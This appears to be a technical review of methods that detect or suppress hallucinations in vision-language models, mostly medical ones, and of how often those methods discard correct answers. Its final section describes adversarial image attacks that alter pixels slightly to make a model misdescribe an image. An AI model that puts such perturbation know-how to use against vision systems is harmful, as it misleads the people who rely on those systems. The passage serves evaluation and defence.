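Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, compare the original image with a uniform grey one, a scrambled one, no image and a hard negative. They used 100 questions from each of four medical tests. Two of their main measures are:

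Visual Reliance Score = accuracy with the original image − accuracy with the scrambled image

Visual Hallucination Rate = questions wrong with the original but right with the scrambled image ÷ all questions

The second name is misleading, because the measure doesn't count invented findings. A model that ignores images gives the same answer both times and scores a perfect 0%, while one that guesses yes-or-no answers at random scores about 25%.

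The researchers also trained a model, CORAL, to depend more on images. Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they gave it one point for a correct answer and half a point if its answer changed when they substituted a hard-negative image. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, and the Visual Hallucination Rate fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. The Visual Reliance Score rose from 12.8 to 16.5 points, an increase that could be due to chance. But CORAL depended on the image less by another measure, since it repeated its answer on 69.8% of the scrambled images, compared with 51.8% for the original model.

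A flaw in the hard negatives may explain part of this. The software looked for a similar image with a different recorded answer, but that answer may belong to a different question. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00, so they could be the same image with two questions. In such cases, the training would reward the model for changing a correct answer.

On the pathology test PathVQA, CORAL's accuracy fell by 5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance, while its Visual Hallucination Rate fell by 12 points. Zafar and colleagues say they would expect this from training that suppresses unchanged answers, "including some that would have been correct". Training can therefore cause false suppression too, and users would have no record of the lost answers.

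Adding the Visual Reliance Score to the Visual Hallucination Rate gives the share of questions that a model gets right only with the original image. A filter would withhold the model's other correct answers, because they are also right without the original image. The table applies this calculation to CORAL, the original model and two other versions of it, for all 400 questions.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | False suppression rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy of released answers |
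|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 226 | 119 | 88 | 53% | 56.5% | 55.4% |
| Further trained on text | 225 | 117 | 83 | 52% | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| Further trained on images and text | 235 | 142 | 99 | 60% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 253 | 163 | 116 | 64% | 63.3% | 74.4% |

For the first three models, the filter would discard more than half of the correct answers without making the released answers more accurate. For CORAL, it would raise accuracy by 11 points, but users would receive 90 correct answers instead of 253.

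The results for the two further-trained versions come from an earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026). Other researchers had trained these versions by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. In the version trained on images and text, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, a gain that could be due to chance, while the share of answers that changed when the image changed fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. An orchestrator's developer should therefore remeasure false suppression after every update to a component model.

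*Beyond Accuracy* describes the changed images as randomly chosen images from the same test, while the later paper describes them as scrambled patches. But the results for the three models in both papers are the same apart from rounding, so at least one description is probably wrong. If the models saw other patients' images, some of the repeated answers would have been correct for those images too, and repeating them would not indicate a problem.

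Comparing a model's reasoning as well as its answers might keep some correct answers from being suppressed. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the images with blanks lowered the accuracy of five models by roughly a quarter, but lowered scores for their written reasoning by 30% to 51%. But the scoring used a checklist prepared for each question, which an orchestrator wouldn't have for a new patient. Checking only whether a response mentions visual details isn't enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 68% to 74% of responses described something in the image, and more than half of those kept the same answer when the image changed.

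### Models that notice a missing image but ignore one that is there

Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when it received no X-ray, so it passes an image-absent probe. The probe would suppress none of its correct answers and catch none of its errors. But Gemma repeated 46% of its originally correct answers when given an X-ray that contradicted them.

An altered image can give the same kind of cue if the change is obvious. When Lotfinia and colleagues sent a cat photograph, Gemma declined to answer 1,562 times on the grounds that the image showed no chest. Another patient's chest X-ray contains no such cue, so a model has to read it to detect that the answer should change.

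A model may point out a problem with the image without changing its answer. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar and colleagues asked whether a patient's liver was normal and replaced the CT scan with a chest X-ray. The model trained only on text wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, then concluded that the liver looked normal.

A model can thus have a low false suppression rate on an image-absent probe simply because it readily declines to answer. In *MedVIGIL*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% with clear images to 9.1% without any. A matching filter would therefore suppress at most 14% of its correct answers, a much smaller share than for most of the models above. But *MedVIGIL* offers an explicit option to decline, so the low figure may partly reflect refusals.

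### Looking for mirages inside the model

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal activations, which might contain evidence that the answers don't. But the training labels were based on the models' outputs with and without the image. A model like Gemma, which reliably declines to answer when the image is missing, would therefore get the "non-mirage" label even for answers that didn't depend on the image.

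To stop the classifiers from relying on a question's topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same wording but opposite labels. Classifiers trained on these pairs used the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. With only the activations from the run with the image, they were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 57% to 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored 45% to 67%.

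Accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when the classifiers used the difference between activations with and without the image:

Δh = h(image) − h(no image)

This comparison needs the same second run as an ordinary probe, so it saves no calls. The run without the image also helped determine the label, which gives the comparison an advantage it may not have in real use.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one drawn from the text and one from a false internal picture. They base this on differences between tests. On VQA-RAD, GPT-5-mini labeled 2,909 of the 2,969 questions with mirage-like responses as needing an image, which makes answering from the text alone less plausible. On MMMU-Pro, a more general test, it labeled only 1,139 of 1,975 as needing one. The classifiers also worked best on VQA-RAD, as one would expect if a single mechanism dominated there.

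If the hypothesis is right, removing textual clues from training data would reduce only the mirages drawn from the text. But when the researchers trained classifiers only on questions that seemed to need an image, accuracy on the other two tests did not improve. They also did not test whether altering the activations would make a mirage disappear. Even if the hypothesis is right, an orchestrator could not tell the two kinds of mirage apart, because both would appear as a repeated answer.

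Hao and Floresca object that the labels ignore whether the original answer was correct, so a sound reading that agrees with the language prior also counts as a mirage. Their classifiers distinguished cases where MedGemma answered a question about a degraded image from cases where it declined. Given a random case of each kind, the classifiers ranked the two correctly 90% to 99% of the time. But they predict only whether MedGemma will answer, not whether the image supports its answer.

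In the pneumothorax study, a simple classifier could detect the collapsed lung from the activations of the two models that always answered "no", even though this information had not affected their answers. Image content in a model's activations therefore does not prove that its answer is grounded in the image, although such a classifier might recover diagnoses that the model misses.

Other detectors check for hallucinations while the model writes, which avoids a second query. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven of them on six models' descriptions of everyday photographs. They compared the detectors with a rule that uses only how late in the description an object appears, since models tend to hallucinate more towards the end. Given one hallucinated object and one real one, this rule ranked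 them correctly 80% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the best detector.

Some of the detectors had mostly learned the same rule. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank image but kept the description, two detectors based on the model's attention performed almost as well as before for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so they would fail a counterfactual probe. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier and both detectors fell to near chance.

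Combining all seven detectors with word position worked better. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, average precision rose from 0.51 with position alone to 0.71 with the combination. Average precision is the share of flagged objects that are hallucinations, averaged over different levels of strictness. By this average, about 29% of the objects the combined detector flagged were in the photograph, so deleting every flagged object would also remove correct details.

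## CoEV and SCI: masking or blanking the image within one model

An orchestrator can have an answer that a probe flags corrected, adjust the model's choice of words as it writes, or rephrase the question, instead of deleting the answer. Two systems from 2026 use the first two methods, each with a single model. Counter-Evidence Verification (CoEV) masks the part of a medical image behind each claim and rewrites claims that it judges unsound. Self-Critical Inference (SCI) runs the model on blank or noisy copies of the image and subtracts the resulting predictions. Neither study counts the correct answers that its system altered, but two studies of the older method behind SCI show how large such losses can be.

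### How CoEV tests a claim

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, describe the following steps:

1. A parser picks out each claim that a finding is present, such as fluid around the lungs.
2. A component that they call a "radiology expert" marks the region of the image that belongs to the claim and gives a confidence from 0 to 1. Any confidence above zero is enough to continue.
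3. The software blacks out that region, leaves the rest of the image alone, and runs the model again.
4. If the claim appears in the new output, CoEV treats it as ungrounded. If the claim has gone, CoEV treats it as grounded.
5. CoEV combines this result with a separate judgement of whether the claim is factually correct.

A report with five located findings therefore takes six runs of the model, plus any rewriting. Because the parser picks out only positive findings, CoEV does not test negative statements such as "the lungs are clear", so it won't suppress correct ones or catch fabricated ones.

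The last step sorts claims into four groups:

| | Claim disappears under the mask | Claim survives the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | Q1: grounded | Q4: hallucinated |
| Factually wrong | Q2: hallucinated | Q3: hallucinated |

CoEV thus counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model still makes it after the region is masked. But a model can repeat a true claim because the disease also shows elsewhere in the image, as happened when radiologists read masked X-rays in Lotfinia and colleagues' audit. CoEV also lacks that audit's control, a mask of the same size elsewhere in the image. Instead, Zhou and colleagues give one example of a patient with several diseases, where masking one region removed only the claim about that region.

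The paper is inconsistent about whether the software rewrites the true claims in Q4. According to the text, it rewrites sentences in Q2, Q3 and Q4, but under the formula for the final report it rewrites only those in Q2 and Q3. The paper also seems inconsistent about which claims belong in Q2. By the formula, a Q2 claim disappears under the mask, but the paper's illustrated Q2 claim survives it, and the text describes Q2 as "language-driven bias". If Q2 means true claims that survive the mask, the software rewrites them under both the text and the formula.

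For questions with fixed answers, the correction formula appears to reverse yes-or-no answers that fall in Q2 or Q3. This corrects wrong answers, but it also makes right answers wrong when CoEV has misjudged them.

### What CoEV's corrections achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested CoEV's detection of hallucinations on four open models, two of them specialised in medicine. Given one hallucinated output and one sound one, CoEV ranked the hallucinated one as more suspect 50% to 65% of the time for X-ray reports and 66% to 77% of the time for answers to questions about images. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. CoEV beat three other detectors in 14 of 16 comparisons. The labels came from GREEN, a model that compares outputs with reference answers, so these scores should fall when CoEV flags a true claim because the model still makes it after masking.

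CoEV's corrections raised accuracy on both sets of questions, MIMIC-VQA (chest X-rays) and VQA-RAD. The published accuracies also limit how many correct answers CoEV can have made wrong, because any such answer must be among the wrong answers at the end. The table gives this upper limit as a share of the originally correct answers, which is the final error rate divided by the original accuracy.

| Model | MIMIC-VQA, before and after | Correct answers lost, at most | VQA-RAD, before and after | Correct answers lost, at most |
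|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-3B | 51.8% → 79.0% | 41% | 71.3% → 78.1% | 31% |
| InternVL-8B | 60.4% → 74.1% | 43% | 76.9% → 82.5% | 23% |
| LLaVA-Med | 68.6% → 79.0% | 31% | 71.4% → 85.7% | 20% |
| Lingshu-7B | 64.4% → 78.2% | 34% | 78.1% → 91.2% | 11% |

The true losses could be anywhere between zero and these limits. In every row, CoEV corrected more answers than it spoiled.

These gains depend heavily on the judgement of factual correctness, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain how the software makes that judgement for a new patient, who has no reference report. If the software used the reference answers during the tests, a hospital could not reproduce the gains. The mask added little in an experiment on reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays. The experiment measured F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of relevant items found.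 The mask alone raised F1 from 0.506 to 0.546, the factual judgement alone raised it to 0.599, and the two together raised it to 0.611.

CoEV also improved most of the written reports. With InternVL-8B on MIMIC-CXR, the F1 score for five key findings rose from 49.8% to 65.0%, and the hallucination rate per finding fell from 49.1% to 38.7%. But on IU-Xray, a second collection, LLaVA-Med's score for the five findings fell from 22.8% to 12.5%. Its hallucination rates also fell slightly, so the drop more likely came from losing true findings than from adding false ones. LLaVA-Med's score over 14 categories rose from 43.4% to 57.5%. If those categories include "no finding", as the standard list does, deleting findings from healthy patients' reports could raise this score. Lingshu-7B's hallucination rate per sentence on IU-Xray rose from 1.9% to 10.8%.

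### Visual contrastive decoding

SCI acts earlier, while the model is still choosing its words. It extends visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. At each step, a model gives every possible next word (or part of a word) a raw score called a logit. The higher a word's logit, the more probable the word, and a lead of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. VCD calculates the logits twice, with the original image and with a copy covered in random noise, and combines them:

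New score = (1 + α) × logit with the image − α × logit with the noisy copy

The number α sets the strength of the subtraction, and Leng and colleagues set it to 1. The formula is the same as adding α × Δ to the original logit, where Δ is the word's logit with the real image minus its logit with the noisy copy.

Leng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a black banana. As they added noise to the image, the model gave "black" less probability and began to favour "yellow" and "green", the usual colours. Subtracting the noisy prediction therefore raises the score of "black" relative to those colours.

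The subtraction cannot catch a model that ignores images completely. Each word's logit is the same with the original image as with the altered one, so Δ is zero and the output does not change. VCD can help only when the image has some influence and the language prior outweighs it. A matching filter would at least flag the repeated answer.

VCD can also demote a correct word that the language prior favours. Suppose the photograph shows a ripe yellow banana with brown spots, and the model must name the banana's main colour. The numbers below are invented.

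| | "Yellow" (correct) | "Brown" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the photograph | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit with the noisy copy | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Δ | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Score after subtraction, α = 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Probability before | 73% | 27% |
| Probability after | 38% | 62% |

"Yellow" already had a high score without the photograph, so the photograph raised it only a little. The spots raised the low score of "brown" much more, and VCD favors words whose scores the image raises most. VCD could suppress a correct diagnosis of a common disease in the same way if the scan also contains a hint of a rare one.

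Leng and colleagues recognised that subtraction can penalise valid outputs, since a model's predictions from a noised image still reflect grammar and common sense. They therefore added a plausibility filter, which keeps a word only if its original probability is at least β times that of the leading word. With their β of 0.1, "brown" needs 7.3% and has 27%, so it passes the filter and still beats "yellow".

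VCD raised accuracy in every comparison Leng and colleagues ran on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a photograph. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on everyday photographs rose from 83.3% to 87.7% when the absent objects in the questions were chosen at random.

### Counting the answers that subtraction spoils

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that these improvements have little to do with hallucinations. They found that altered images push models towards "no", so subtracting the prediction made from the altered image pushes them towards "yes". This raises accuracy when a model says "no" too often and lowers it otherwise. On the POPE questions built from one set of photographs, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set, where the model already said "yes" slightly too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

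Half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, so the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers determine the number of correct "no" answers. On the harder set, the model correctly answered "no" to 77% of questions about absent objects before VCD and to 65% after it. VCD therefore eliminated at least 16% of the correct "no" answers, which in a medical test would be correct reports that a condition is absent.

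Telling the model "Answer Yes if possible" also improved accuracy on the first set, although less than VCD did. When the model sampled its words at random, the plausibility filter alone produced gains similar to those of the full methods, because it removes unlikely words. Yin and colleagues ask that future studies report how many correct answers a method mistakenly alters.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) do so in *CONCOR*, a test of 2,000 photographs, each with a question about which of five objects it shows. They left out the plausibility filter to isolate the effect of the subtraction. Subtraction favours the correct object over a hallucinated one only if the real image raised the correct object's logit more than the hallucinated one's, the condition that "yellow" failed. Under VCD, LLaVA-1.5-7B met this condition, averaged over the wrong options, on 41.6% of questions.

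The table compares VCD with three related methods. ICD disturbs the instruction instead of the image, while SID and AvisC alter the visual information inside the model. Before any subtraction, the model answered 71.1% of the questions correctly.

| Method | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers turned right | Share of correct answers lost | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
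| VCD | 100 | 62 | 7.0% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 8 | 135 | 0.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 81 | 288 | 5.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 15 | 255 | 1.1% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

SID and AvisC reached similar accuracies at α = 1, but SID spoiled more than five times as many correct answers. Tripling α lowered SID's accuracy and raised AvisC's, which a developer would not have expected from the accuracies at α = 1 alone. The results also depend on the model. ICD lost very little with LLaVA-1.5-7B but cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8% with InstructBLIP-13B.

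### SCI: several altered images and several wordings

SCI addresses both a model's reliance on the language prior and its sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, run the model on up to three altered images and three reworded prompts. One image is entirely black, and the other two have different amounts of noise. One prompt asks the model to attend to details in the image, another switches between English and Chinese, and the third tells the model that it is a clever student.

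SCI computes two quantities for each possible next word:

T = the word's highest logit across all the wordings, with the original image

V = the word's logit with the original image and wording − its average logit across the altered images

It then adds them, after dividing each by a constant, to get the word's final score:

Final score = T ÷ τ₁ + V ÷ τ₂

The subscript in SCI₃, SCI₅ and SCI₇ is the total number of model runs, including the original. SCI₃ uses one altered image and one new wording, SCI₅ uses two of each, and SCI₇ uses three of each. Tang and colleagues set τ₂ to 0.2 for all three versions and τ₁ to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 respectively, so the visual difference V has 7.5 to 12.5 times the weight of T. In VCD, by contrast, the difference has the same weight as the original logit when α is 1.

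In the banana example, suppose rewording changes nothing and the altered images give the same logits as the noisy copy. SCI₅ scores "yellow" at 4 ÷ 2 + 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 and "brown" at 3 ÷ 2 + 2 ÷ 0.2 = 11.5. The wrong word, "brown", now has a probability of 99.9%, unless the plausibility filter removes it.

The researchers tested SCI on six established question sets with two older open models, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each model, they also selected hard questions, on which the model either gave the same wrong answer with the original and altered images or changed its answer when the question was reworded. The table gives the accuracy on these questions. The times are averages for Qwen2-VL on MMStar, one of the six sets, using one A800 graphics processor.

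| Version | LLaVA-NeXT, hard questions | Qwen2-VL, hard questions | Time per question, runs in sequence | Time per question, runs in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 14.5% | 540 ms | 540 ms |
| SCI₃ | 32.7% | 26.9% | 1,600 ms | 697 ms |
| SCI₅ | 34.2% | 29.5% | 2,707 ms | 978 ms |
| SCI₇ | 34.9% | 31.7% | 3,611 ms | 1,343 ms |

VCD reached 27.9% and 23.1% on the same questions. Most of SCI's gain comes from the first two extra runs, and the altered images account for nearly all of the gain. Qwen2-VL reached 28.5% with two altered images and no rewording, but only 15.0% with two rewordings and no altered images. With batching, SCI₇ takes about 2.5 times as long as the original model instead of 6.7 times, although the processor still has to handle seven inputs.

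The hard questions favour SCI because of how the researchers chose them. The first group includes only questions on which the model repeated a *wrong* answer when shown the altered images. It therefore contains no repeated correct answers, which are the ones SCI could falsely suppress. LLaVA-NeXT scored 0% on this group before SCI, so SCI could not lower its score. The gains are also smaller on hard questions selected for the other model. SCI₅ raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by 15.4 points on the hard questions selected for it but by 3.7 points on those selected for Qwen2-VL.

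SCI₅ barely changed accuracy on the full sets, where correct answers were at risk. LLaVA-NeXT went from 70.5% to 70.8% and Qwen2-VL from 80.6% to 81.0%. Qwen2-VL's net gain was about 53 questions out of 13,251, which could be the balance of many more corrections and losses. A filter that dropped every answer the model repeated on the black image would have done far more damage. Qwen2-VL scored 34.8% with black images, so by the bounds used earlier for matching filters, it would have lost at least 19% of its correct answers.

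The plausibility filter keeps SCI's losses small. Qwen2-VL originally scored 81.1% on Tang and colleagues' validation questions. With SCI₅, it scored 81.0% with the filter and 68.9% without it. Without the filter, SCI₅ must therefore have changed at least 15% of the model's originally correct answers to wrong ones.

The two kinds of test also used different filter settings. On the hard questions, β was 0.3, which lets SCI₅ choose any word whose T is within 2.4 of the leader's. On the full sets, β was 0.8, which shrinks that margin to 0.45. In the banana example, "yellow" leads by 1.0, so "brown" wins under the looser setting but is excluded under the stricter one. The large gains on hard questions and the small net changes on full sets therefore come from different settings, and a hospital would have to choose one before knowing whether a question was hard.

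### What later versions changed

Some successors to VCD alter only part of the image. *Envision, Attend, Then Respond*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, deals with pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as an animal with an extra leg. An image generator produces a more typical version of the picture. The system compares the two versions to find the unexpected parts, replaces those parts with padding, and subtracts the model's prediction for the padded image from its prediction for the original.

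On VLMBias, a test of such pictures, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 31.4% overall and from 0% to 25.8% on pictures of animals. The system worked best when it padded about 10% of the image. *Envision, Attend, Then Respond* reports that padding half of it lowered the VLMBias score to 24.6% and attributes such declines to the loss of useful visual detail. On a second test of strange pictures, the model improved in most of the 26 categories but got worse in four, so more precise masking does not protect every correct answer.

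DeGF, another successor, generates a new image from the model's first answer and queries the model about that image too. It adds the two predictions if they agree and subtracts one from the other if they differ. In this method, agreement supports the answer, because an image generated from a false answer should differ visibly from the real one.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces subtraction with a penalty. Its system, SAFE, blanks the visual features inside the model and penalises words that are not sufficiently more likely with the real image. This signal is weak. It ranked a hallucinated word and a sound word correctly 59% of the time. Among the tenth of words that depended least on the image, only 1.6% were hallucinations by the test's labels, so penalising them all would almost always penalise sound words. SAFE did well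 on a test of open-ended answers. It did worse on the science questions in MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, where many answers require knowledge that no image contains. It scored 23.3% on those questions, against 32.0% for ordinary sampling.

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) compares pairs of original and edited images in advance, rather than when the user asks a question. Its system, CIPHER, uses these comparisons to estimate which directions in a model's internal features correspond to hallucination, and removes those directions when the model answers.

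### Ask4VG: choosing a question that needs the image

The wording of a question can lead a model to guess. In *Ask4VG*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) use probes to choose a better wording before the model gives its final answer. They ask the model each medical question separately with the original image, a perturbed copy, a blank image and another patient's image. The question's risk score is higher when the answers are more alike. During development, when the correct answer is available, a wrong answer can also raise the score.

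A trained estimator then predicts the risk of the original question and several rewordings, and the system uses the wording with the lowest risk. Some versions also penalise rewordings that drift from the original meaning. The estimator needs the model's answers to all four images for each wording, so comparing three wordings takes twelve queries.

Rewording every question without this check raised the average risk for the small model Qwen2-VL-2B from 0.658 to 0.696 on about 270 held-out questions from VQA-RAD. When the system used predicted risk to choose which questions to reword, it changed only 20.7% of them and lowered the average to 0.623. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 35.6%, or about five more correct answers. The same method also produced five more correct answers in a second test with 300 questions from PMC-VQA, a set based on biomedical figures.

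The effect of rewording a question is hard to predict. Changing "is the mass hyperdense?" to "Is the mass hyperdense on the CT image?" lowered the risk, but changing "are the lungs normal appearing?" to "Are the lungs on this chest X-ray normal?" raised it.

The risk score also penalises sound readings that stay the same after a slight perturbation or also fit the other patient's image. When Zhu and colleagues chose wordings by measured instead of predicted risk, the average risk fell further, to 0.606, but accuracy was 35.2%, slightly lower than with predicted risk. The difference in accuracy amounts to about one question, so it shows only that lower risk did not bring more correct answers. The study does not report how many right answers became wrong after rewording.

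### Correct, subtract or rephrase

The systems differ in how they treat one difficult case, in which a model correctly reads pneumonia from an X-ray but would also have guessed it from the question alone.

| System | Response to a suspicious result | What may happen to the correct answer | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoEV | Rewrites the claim or reverses the answer | Lost if CoEV treats surviving the mask as grounds for correction | Text output |
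| SCI | Subtracts predictions from altered images | Lost if the scan favours another diagnosis much more and the filter lets it through | Logits |
| *Envision, Attend, Then Respond* | Subtracts the prediction from a partly padded image | Lost if the padding leaves a wrong diagnosis with the higher score | Logits and visual features |
| Ask4VG | Asks a reworded question | Kept if the model gives the same answer to the new wording | Text output |

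Ask4VG is the mildest of these methods because it never penalises the answer itself, and it raised accuracy by just under 2 points on both sets of questions. CoEV's reversals are the riskiest for a single answer, because a mistaken reversal gives the doctor the opposite of a correct reading. SCI makes less drastic changes, but the doctor can't see that it changed a word.

Access also limits the choice of method. An orchestrator that receives only text from a commercial model can use CoEV or Ask4VG, but not the methods that subtract logits. For one-word answers to questions with known answers, developers who do have the logits could count how many right answers SCI turns wrong without any extra runs. SCI already calculates the original model's scores, so they would only need to record the word the original model would have output beside the word SCI output.

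## ORCA and MUG: cross-checking several models

An orchestrator can also check a model's answer against other models. ORCA asks several vision models further questions about the same image when their first responses conflict. MUG gives one model in a group an edited image and has the group vote on which model has it. Both systems raised accuracy on standard tests, but neither paper reports how many right answers became wrong. ORCA's published scores for one model imply that, on 300 questions, the system corrected 138 wrong answers and changed 16 right answers to wrong ones.

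### How ORCA collects evidence

*ORCA* (Observe–Reason–Critique–Act; Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025) describes a system that checks a vision-language model of the user's choice. The supervising agent is a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that receives only text, not the image. It can query the model under test and three smaller models: DETR, which detects objects, and PaliGemma and BLIP, which answer questions about images.

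Suppose the user asks whether a photograph of a flying frisbee contains a person. ORCA proceeds as follows:

1. Observe: the agent asks the model under test for a caption and DETR for a list of objects.
2. Reason: the agent turns each response into "yes", "no" or "unclear". If the caption doesn't mention a person, the agent records "unclear" when the scene suggests one and "no" when it doesn't.
3. Critique: fixed rules compare the two verdicts. If DETR found a person, the answer is "yes", whatever the caption contains. If both verdicts are "no", the answer is "no". Anything else needs more evidence.
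4. Act: the agent asks the model under test to describe the disputed person and turns the description into new questions. "The person is wearing a brown shirt" becomes "What objects are wearing a brown shirt?" The agent sends these questions to all the vision models.
5. The agent stores every response in a memory and decides again. After at most three rounds, it settles the answer from the whole record.

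With M vision models and N questions, each round takes up to M × N queries. Asking three models five questions each takes up to 15 queries per round, or 45 over three rounds, plus the first caption and detection. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a photograph, ORCA took about 33 times as long as the model alone, although Yu and colleagues had not optimised their software.

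ORCA varies the question and the model but not the image, so it cannot show whether any of the answers depends on the image, which MARCUS's image-absent query tries to test. The follow-up questions make guessing harder because they don't name the disputed object, but their descriptions of it can reveal what it is. Only people normally wear shirts, so a model could answer "a person" to the question about the brown shirt without using the image. The description also comes from the model being checked, which may have fabricated both the person and the shirt.

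### What ORCA corrected and what it spoiled

Yu and colleagues tested ORCA with three older open models on 300 questions from each of POPE's three subsets. Half of the questions concern objects that are present, as Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra*, explain in their paper on an earlier version of the system. This makes it possible to calculate how many present objects a model correctly confirmed from its F1 score and its number of wrong answers, E:

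Present objects confirmed = F1 × E ÷ (2 × (1 − F1))

With ORCA, mPLUG-Owl gave 16 wrong answers and had an F1 of 0.9437, so it confirmed 134 of the 150 present objects. The table shows the formula's results for the subset in which the absent objects were chosen at random, including results for two attacks on the images, Adversarial Illusions and AttackVLM.

| Model | Images | Accuracy, alone → with ORCA | Present objects confirmed (of 150) | Absent objects denied (of 150) |
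|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | Clean | 54.0% → 94.7% | 150 → 134 | 12 → 150 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Adversarial Illusions | 51.3% → 86.0% | 150 → 114 | 4 → 144 |
| mPLUG-Owl | AttackVLM | 51.0% → 88.7% | 150 → 119 | 3 → 147 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Clean | 75.0% → 93.7% | 120 → 134 | 105 → 147 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Adversarial Illusions | 66.7% → 85.0% | 143 → 111 | 57 → 144 |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM | 71.7% → 86.3% | 144 → 113 | 71 → 146 |
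| Qwen-VL-Chat | Clean | 90.3% → 94.0% | 129 → 132 | 142 → 150 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Adversarial Illusions | 79.7% → 80.3% | 99 → 93 | 140 → 148 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | AttackVLM | 83.7% → 84.3% | 101 → 104 | 150 → 149 |

On clean images, mPLUG-Owl alone answered "yes" to 288 of the 300 questions, so its 150 correct "yes" answers are weak evidence that it read the images correctly. ORCA corrected all 138 of mPLUG-Owl's wrong answers and lost 16 of its 162 correct ones (10%), a worthwhile loss for a model this unreliable.

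For the other two models, the final error counts give only upper limits. ORCA spoiled at most 19 of MiniGPT-4's 225 correct answers (8%) and 18 of Qwen-VL-Chat's 271 (7%). These limits are low, and they cover every kind of loss because ORCA always gives an answer. When it suppresses a correct "yes", it answers "no" and its accuracy falls, whereas a refusal might not be scored.

It is less clear how much the questioning contributes. ORCA's accuracy on clean images was almost the same for all three models, and on a second test of object presence, from the MME benchmark, all three scored exactly 180 points out of 200. Most of ORCA's accuracy may therefore come from the tools the models share, especially DETR. DETR's developers trained its standard version on COCO, the collection of labelled photographs that POPE's questions usually draw on, so it is unusually well suited to POPE. Yu and colleagues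 compare ORCA with each model alone but not with DETR alone, a comparison that would show what the loop adds.

Other cross-checking methods have done worse. The Hydra study by Yu and colleagues reports the same clean POPE scores as ORCA and compares them with two earlier methods. Woodpecker, which checks a model's claims with an object detector and a question-answering model, lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy on the subset with common absent objects from 86% to 72%, so it must have spoiled at least 42 of the model's 258 correct answers. LogicCheckGPT asks a single model logically related questions and looks for contradictions. On the random subset, it reduced the number of present objects that Qwen-VL-Chat confirmed from 129 to 91. Both methods may have done worse because the study ran them with a Llama model instead of GPT-3.5, which their developers had used.

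### Real objects disappear from captions

ORCA also writes captions, starting from those of three models. It keeps what they share and checks other objects they mention often. On 50 images from AMBER, a test of image descriptions, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 84% to 26% for MiniGPT-4 and from 40% to 8% for Qwen-VL-Chat.

AMBER also measures coverage, the share of the real objects that a caption mentions. Yu and colleagues omit it from the ORCA paper, explaining that they designed ORCA to suppress hallucinations, not to find as many objects as possible. The Hydra paper reports coverage, and its other clean AMBER scores match ORCA's.

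| Model | Coverage alone | Coverage with Hydra | Net loss of real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.2% | 52.7% | 20% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 57.8% | 46.9% | 19% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 49.8% | 41.1% | 17% |

The captions lost about a fifth of the real objects they had mentioned. One likely reason is that Hydra rechecks a missing object only if several captions mention it, so an object that only one model correctly identified can drop out unchecked.

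### Attacks on the image

An attacker can cause a model to misdescribe an image by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Adversarial Illusions changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, so that a model's internal representation of the image resembles that of an object that isn't there. AttackVLM pushes the image towards a mismatched picture and caption, with a limit of 8 levels. Yu and colleagues built the attacks with two other models, ImageBind and UniDiffuser, and relied on the attacks also working on the vision models inside ORCA.

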